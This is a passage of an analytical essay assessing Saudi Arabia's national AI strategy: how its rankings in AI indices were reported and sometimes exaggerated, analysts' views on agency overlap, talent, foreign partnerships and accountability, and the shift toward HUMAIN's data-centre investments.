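In April 2026, Arab News wrote that Vision 2030's annual report put Saudi Arabia third in "the global AI index". This cannot be the country's overall rank in Tortoise's index. The ranking most likely comes from Stanford's AI Index for 2025. *Stanford Index places Saudi Arabia among world's AI leaders* (Ismail, 2025) reported that the country ranked third in that index for developing leading AI models, behind the United States and China, and third for AI hiring. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology lists 14th place in the Global AI Index and third place for developing advanced models as separate results. The fifth place that the Saudi Press Agency announced in December 2025 could cause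 similar confusion, because it was for growth of the AI sector.

The ministry's list also contains exaggerations, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia ranked first in the world in "AI security, privacy, and encryption". The claim closely resembles a finding in Stanford's 2026 report that 15 per cent of Saudi Arabia's AI professionals specialise in security, privacy and cryptography, the largest share of any country. A country with such a workforce could still have insecure systems.

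The World Bank's 2026 report adds less independent support than it seems to. According to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, the report placed Saudi Arabia among the top ten countries for private AI investment and among those with the highest net inflows of AI professionals relative to LinkedIn membership. Stanford had already ranked the country tenth for investment and fourth for talent inflows on very similar measures, so the two reports probably share data. The Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, also sat on the World Bank report's advisory panel. The talent finding uses LinkedIn profiles rather than opinions, but it misses people who do not use the site.

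The newest results are in the *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026) by IMD, a Swiss business school. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators in IMD’s 2026 ranking* (2026) reported that the country ranked second of 70 economies for awareness of AI-related cybersecurity risks, and fourth for both companies' adoption of AI and implementation of the national AI strategy. Individual indicators like these can look far better than an overall rank. In the 2025 edition, Saudi Arabia ranked 22nd of 69 overall, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Arabia Rises Five Places to 22nd*.

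IMD combines statistics with a survey of business executives about the country they work in. All three 2026 indicators look like survey questions. The fourth place for implementing the strategy is the most direct outside assessment of how well the government is carrying out its plans, but it probably reflects executives' impressions rather than a check of whether the targets were met.

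## How have analysts judged the strategy?

Most analysts see political backing and money as the strengths of Saudi AI policy, but they are less sure that a top-down plan can produce skilled people, private companies and home-grown technology. Few have judged the strategy by itself, and most assess Saudi AI policy or Vision 2030 as a whole, so their verdicts apply only partly to the strategy. Albright Stonebridge Group assessed the strategy itself in October 2020. Rordorf's *Public-Private Partnerships in AI Emblematic of Saudi Efforts*, written for the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, did so about two years later.

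### The favourable case

In *Saudi Arabia's AI moment*, an opinion article for Arab News, Ibrahim credits the country with clear priorities, agencies with the power to act, and the necessary capital. He contrasts this with Europe, where he sees scattered decisions, cautious investment and slow timetables. He thinks Saudi Arabia was right to build capability first and develop safeguards alongside it.

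The argument is most convincing on government data. Ministries have little reason to share records, but SDAIA can make them do it because the crown prince chairs it. An ordinary ministry would have found it much harder to build SDAIA's National Data Lake. SDAIA also started early, launching its plan two years before ChatGPT pushed AI up most governments' agendas.

Ibrahim's other main evidence, the country's first place for government strategy in the Global AI Index, is weaker. Serena Cesareo, who co-wrote the index, told Arab News that this rank was directly linked to the size of the state's AI budgets. The rank therefore reflects promised spending more than the quality of the planning.

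Steady funding matters, as an older Saudi plan shows. *How Saudi Arabia Bent China to Its Technoscientific Ambitions* (Alsudairi, Hai and Alahmad, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes a national science plan whose first phase ran from 2008 to 2014 with $2 billion in funding. Saudi Arabia rose from 39th in 2012 to 31st in 2015 in the Nature Index, which ranks countries by research output. Progress then stalled, and the state science agency blamed gaps in funding after the first phase ended. NSDAI has no published budget, so outsiders cannot tell whether its funding is any more secure.

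### Thin detail and overlapping mandates

Albright Stonebridge Group found little concrete detail in the strategy about how SDAIA would carry it out. It also could not tell where SDAIA's authority ended and that of the communications ministry, the telecoms regulator and the investment ministry began. It expected overlaps and gaps to cause confusion for several months.

SDAIA's statement that its National Information Center hosted all government data contradicted the communications ministry's Cloud First Policy of 2019. The policy required only the two most sensitive levels of data to stay in the government cloud and allowed private companies to store the rest. Cloud providers therefore could not tell from the two documents whether they still had a market for storing government data.

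Later decisions cleared up some of this. SDAIA became the supervisor of the Personal Data Protection Law, which settled who regulates personal data. Its data-sharing platform lets public bodies keep information in their own systems, so "all government data" was probably never a literal rule. But the state is still adding to its own capacity. Oxford Business Group reports that the government launched Hexagon, a $2.7 billion data centre for government use, in early 2026.

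The wider overlap between agencies grew in 2021, when the government created separate authorities for digital government and for research and innovation. Alsudairi and colleagues note that Saudi agencies have long had overlapping mandates. To manage this, the government makes the new bodies answer to powerful central councils and seats officials from one agency on the boards of others. The communications minister, for example, chairs the board of the state science agency. This may keep agencies working towards the same goals, but companies still have to find out which agency to ask for permission.

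In late 2022, Rordorf thought SDAIA had done little to implement the strategy beyond holding summits and signing partnerships. Saudi bodies and mostly Western companies had just announced about 40 agreements at that year's Global AI Summit. This was somewhat harsh, because the government had already issued the data protection law, and the roadmap scheduled many initiatives to start only in 2022 and 2023. Her criticism of the lack of public training was more justified, since SDAIA's programme to train a million citizens began only in late 2024, four years after the strategy's launch.

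### State-led growth and the supply of talent

Joe White, Cesareo's co-author, told Arab News in 2024 that Gulf governments "sort of think it's the state's job" to develop AI. He warned that a country that invests only in infrastructure and advanced models could hold back the wider growth of companies and ideas.

Cesareo was puzzled at the time about where the promised $40 billion would go, but this is clearer now. The OECD's *HumAIn* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, describes PIF's allocation as focused on energy, data centres, semiconductors and connectivity. White had worried about a similar concentration.

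The results of the older science plan also support White's warning. Alsudairi and colleagues found that the plan raised research output, but links between research and industry stayed weak. The state set up an incubator, an investment company and university technology parks, but these did not create a start-up culture able to use the new research. NSDAI could easily repeat this pattern, because public money can raise the number of papers far more directly than it can produce 300 viable start-ups.

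The best reply is that some parts of AI are too expensive to leave to private investors. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, written for the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2026) puts the cost of one gigawatt of computing capacity at $30 billion to $50 billion. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) He argues that sovereign funds can wait decades for a return, and points to South Korea, where the state led the development of strategic industries. This is a good argument for public investment in data centres, but a weaker one for expecting smaller Saudi companies to grow up around them.

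White thought the United Arab Emirates was more likely than Saudi Arabia to attract specialists from abroad, though Saudi Arabia's high net inflow of AI professionals since then partly counters that view. Training Saudis is harder than recruiting abroad. In *Vision 2030 in the Home Stretch*, a Carnegie paper, Leber (2025) found that education spending rose by only 1 per cent between 2016 and 2023, while employers kept complaining that they could not find Saudis with the right skills. Officials said they were achieving more with less. Short courses can spread basic AI literacy cheaply, but the 5,000 experts the strategy calls for need years of good schooling and university research.

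Education may not be the only obstacle. According to Rordorf, only 17 per cent of Saudi graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics went on to work in those fields. If suitable jobs were scarce, more courses alone would not have helped.

### Dependence on foreign partners

Rordorf also observed that foreign companies did much of the country's advanced AI work. She said that such companies had in the past taken over projects instead of teaching local staff to run them, and she expected partners such as IBM and Intel to do the same with Saudi ministries' AI projects.

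The strongest counterargument comes from the Carnegie study, in which Alsudairi and colleagues contend that the Saudi state sets the terms of its technology deals with China because it has clear priorities and supplies much of the capital. They examined 20 joint projects launched between 2007 and 2021 and found that 95 per cent included research and development. Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies, had also set up training for thousands of Saudis.

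This evidence is limited because the researchers classified projects by the wording of plans and reports, which shows what the partners intended but not how much knowledge Saudis gained. Each of the 20 projects also came from a different field, and only one was in AI. The researchers describe a shortage of Saudi talent and weak personal ties with Chinese institutions.

Bargaining power also depends on what a country is buying. Saudi Arabia can make many suppliers of cloud services or training compete for its business, but it has far fewer sources of the most advanced chips, and the American government controls their export. In *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening*, written for the Washington Institute, Dent (2026) urges the American government to grant access in phases, monitor how the technology is used and set enforceable limits on Chinese access. She sees Saudi Arabia shifting from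 buying access towards owning data centres and Arabic language models, while still relying heavily on foreign hardware, software and expertise.

*Saudi Arabia's AI Ambition*, from the Pakistani research institute ISSI, argues that the strategy's success depends on whether partnerships lead to Saudi research, intellectual property and products that sell. Foreign help was always part of NSDAI, so the presence of IBM or Huawei is a failure only if Saudi organisations still cannot manage without them in 2030.

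### Accountability and privacy

Andrew Leber criticises Vision 2030 as a whole, arguing that Saudi officials answer to the crown prince and each other, and hardly at all to the public. The economist Essam al-Zamil has been in detention since 2017, reportedly for criticising the plan to sell shares in the oil company Aramco, and the security services still arrest people for critical comments online. With so little open debate, mistakes can go unnoticed and officials can exaggerate successes.

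Leber's main example is tourism, where pilgrims produced much of what looked like a boom in leisure travel. Officially, only 12 per cent of international visits in 2023 were religious. But Leber found in the tourism ministry's data that Mecca accounted for 60 per cent of the increase in foreign overnight stays and more than 80 per cent of the increase in spending.

The example is also a partial reply, because Leber could correct the official story using detailed figures the ministry had published. *Vision 2030 under pressure* (Szalai, 2026), a paper for the Dutch institute Clingendael, similarly checks a government claim that 80 per cent of Vision 2030's indicators had met their 2024 targets on time. Using the detailed results, Szalai put the figure at 70 per cent. Outsiders can therefore check parts of Vision 2030 even without a free press, but they have much less information about NSDAI.

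A year later, Leber's *The Iran War Isn't the Only Challenge Facing Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030* (2026) described a small opening for public criticism. King Saud University planned to close departments including history and Arabic, commentators objected loudly, and the university backed down. The critics could present themselves as loyal to Vision 2030, which made it safer to object. Critics might be able to question whether SDAIA's training leads to jobs on the same terms, but questioning how the state uses citizens' data would be far riskier.

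The data is held by the National Information Center, which was traditionally under the Interior Ministry before it moved to SDAIA in 2019, as Albright Stonebridge Group noted. Combining records from many agencies makes services faster, but it can also make it easier to profile individuals, in a country that arrests online critics. The data protection law is the obvious safeguard, but SDAIA enforces it and would have to apply it to itself.

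### HUMAIN, PIF and the turn to computing capacity

The strategy still shapes SDAIA's work on training, data and regulation, but it no longer explains the country's largest AI investments. SDAIA set no target for chips or computing capacity in 2020, but these have been the main focus of Saudi AI policy since 2025, largely through HUMAIN.

In November 2026 Aramco finished buying 49 per cent of HUMAIN, leaving PIF with 51 per cent. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reports that Aramco is contributing about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026 and that HUMAIN plans 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. At Soliman's prices, that capacity would cost $90 billion to $150 billion, between four and eight times the strategy's total investment target. Aramco's cash equals 22 per cent of the target for local investment, although Aramco is state-controlled.

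Oxford Business Group presents HUMAIN as the next step after the strategy, taking the country from SDAIA's policy framework to large-scale implementation. HUMAIN does continue SDAIA's general aim of building a Saudi AI industry, but it is already looking for foreign customers, whereas SDAIA left exports until after 2030. In October 2026 it signed up Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). The ambition has also grown. The goal at the strategy's launch was a place in the top 15, but Martin (2026), in *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, describes a bet that Saudi Arabia can join the United States and China as an AI superpower.

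Oxford Business Group also attributes a plan for 1.5 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 to a "National Data Strategy". That figure is not in NSDAI, so it must either come from a later plan or be mislabelled.

The crown prince chairs both SDAIA and PIF, so he can coordinate them easily but can also change direction without revising the strategy. PIF's own plan now matters more for large investments. In February 2026, The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia wealth fund set to announce strategy revamp, sources say* (2026) listed AI among the expected priorities. But the 2026–2030 strategy that PIF (2026) announced in April names six areas for developing the domestic economy, which include tourism and clean energy but not AI. HUMAIN may belong to a separate portfolio for strategic assets, and PIF's governor still mentioned AI among the fund's strategic sectors. Even so, PIF's new emphasis on returns and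 efficiency suggests that AI projects will have to compete harder for money.

Money is tighter than it was in 2020. Szalai reports a budget deficit of 5.3 per cent in 2025, a 15 per cent cut in PIF's new strategy, and foreign investment at a third of its target by early 2026. He also describes AI as one of the main beneficiaries of the government's January 2026 review of Vision 2030. Other projects fared much worse, including The Line, the planned linear city in NEOM. This directly affects NSDAI, which had planned to use NEOM as a test bed. Szalai expects data centres to play a larger part there, partly because seawater can cool them. NEOM may therefore do more to run AI for distant customers than to test it on residents.

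The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, starting a war in which Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March. Leber wrote in May that ambitious Saudi plans for domestic AI investment were "at best on pause". Two weeks later, Soliman responded to such views in general, arguing that the Gulf still had capital, cheap energy and a good location. A request from South Asia, for example, takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to reach the Gulf and return, compared with 150 to 200 for the American east coast. He conceded that the war had strained Gulf budgets and that some American companies were waiting to see what happened.

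By September, the evidence supported Soliman's view. Dent reported that HUMAIN had declared its AI infrastructure operational and announced a series of deals within a week, including one with AMD and Cisco for a gigawatt of capacity by 2030. The war had raised the cost of insurance and protection but had not driven companies away. Building data centres is still harder than signing deals, however. HUMAIN and the telecoms company stc agreed in December 2025 to work towards a joint data-centre venture, but in June 2026 they needed another six months to settle the terms, according to Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain, stc extend MoU for Saudi AI data center venture* (2026).
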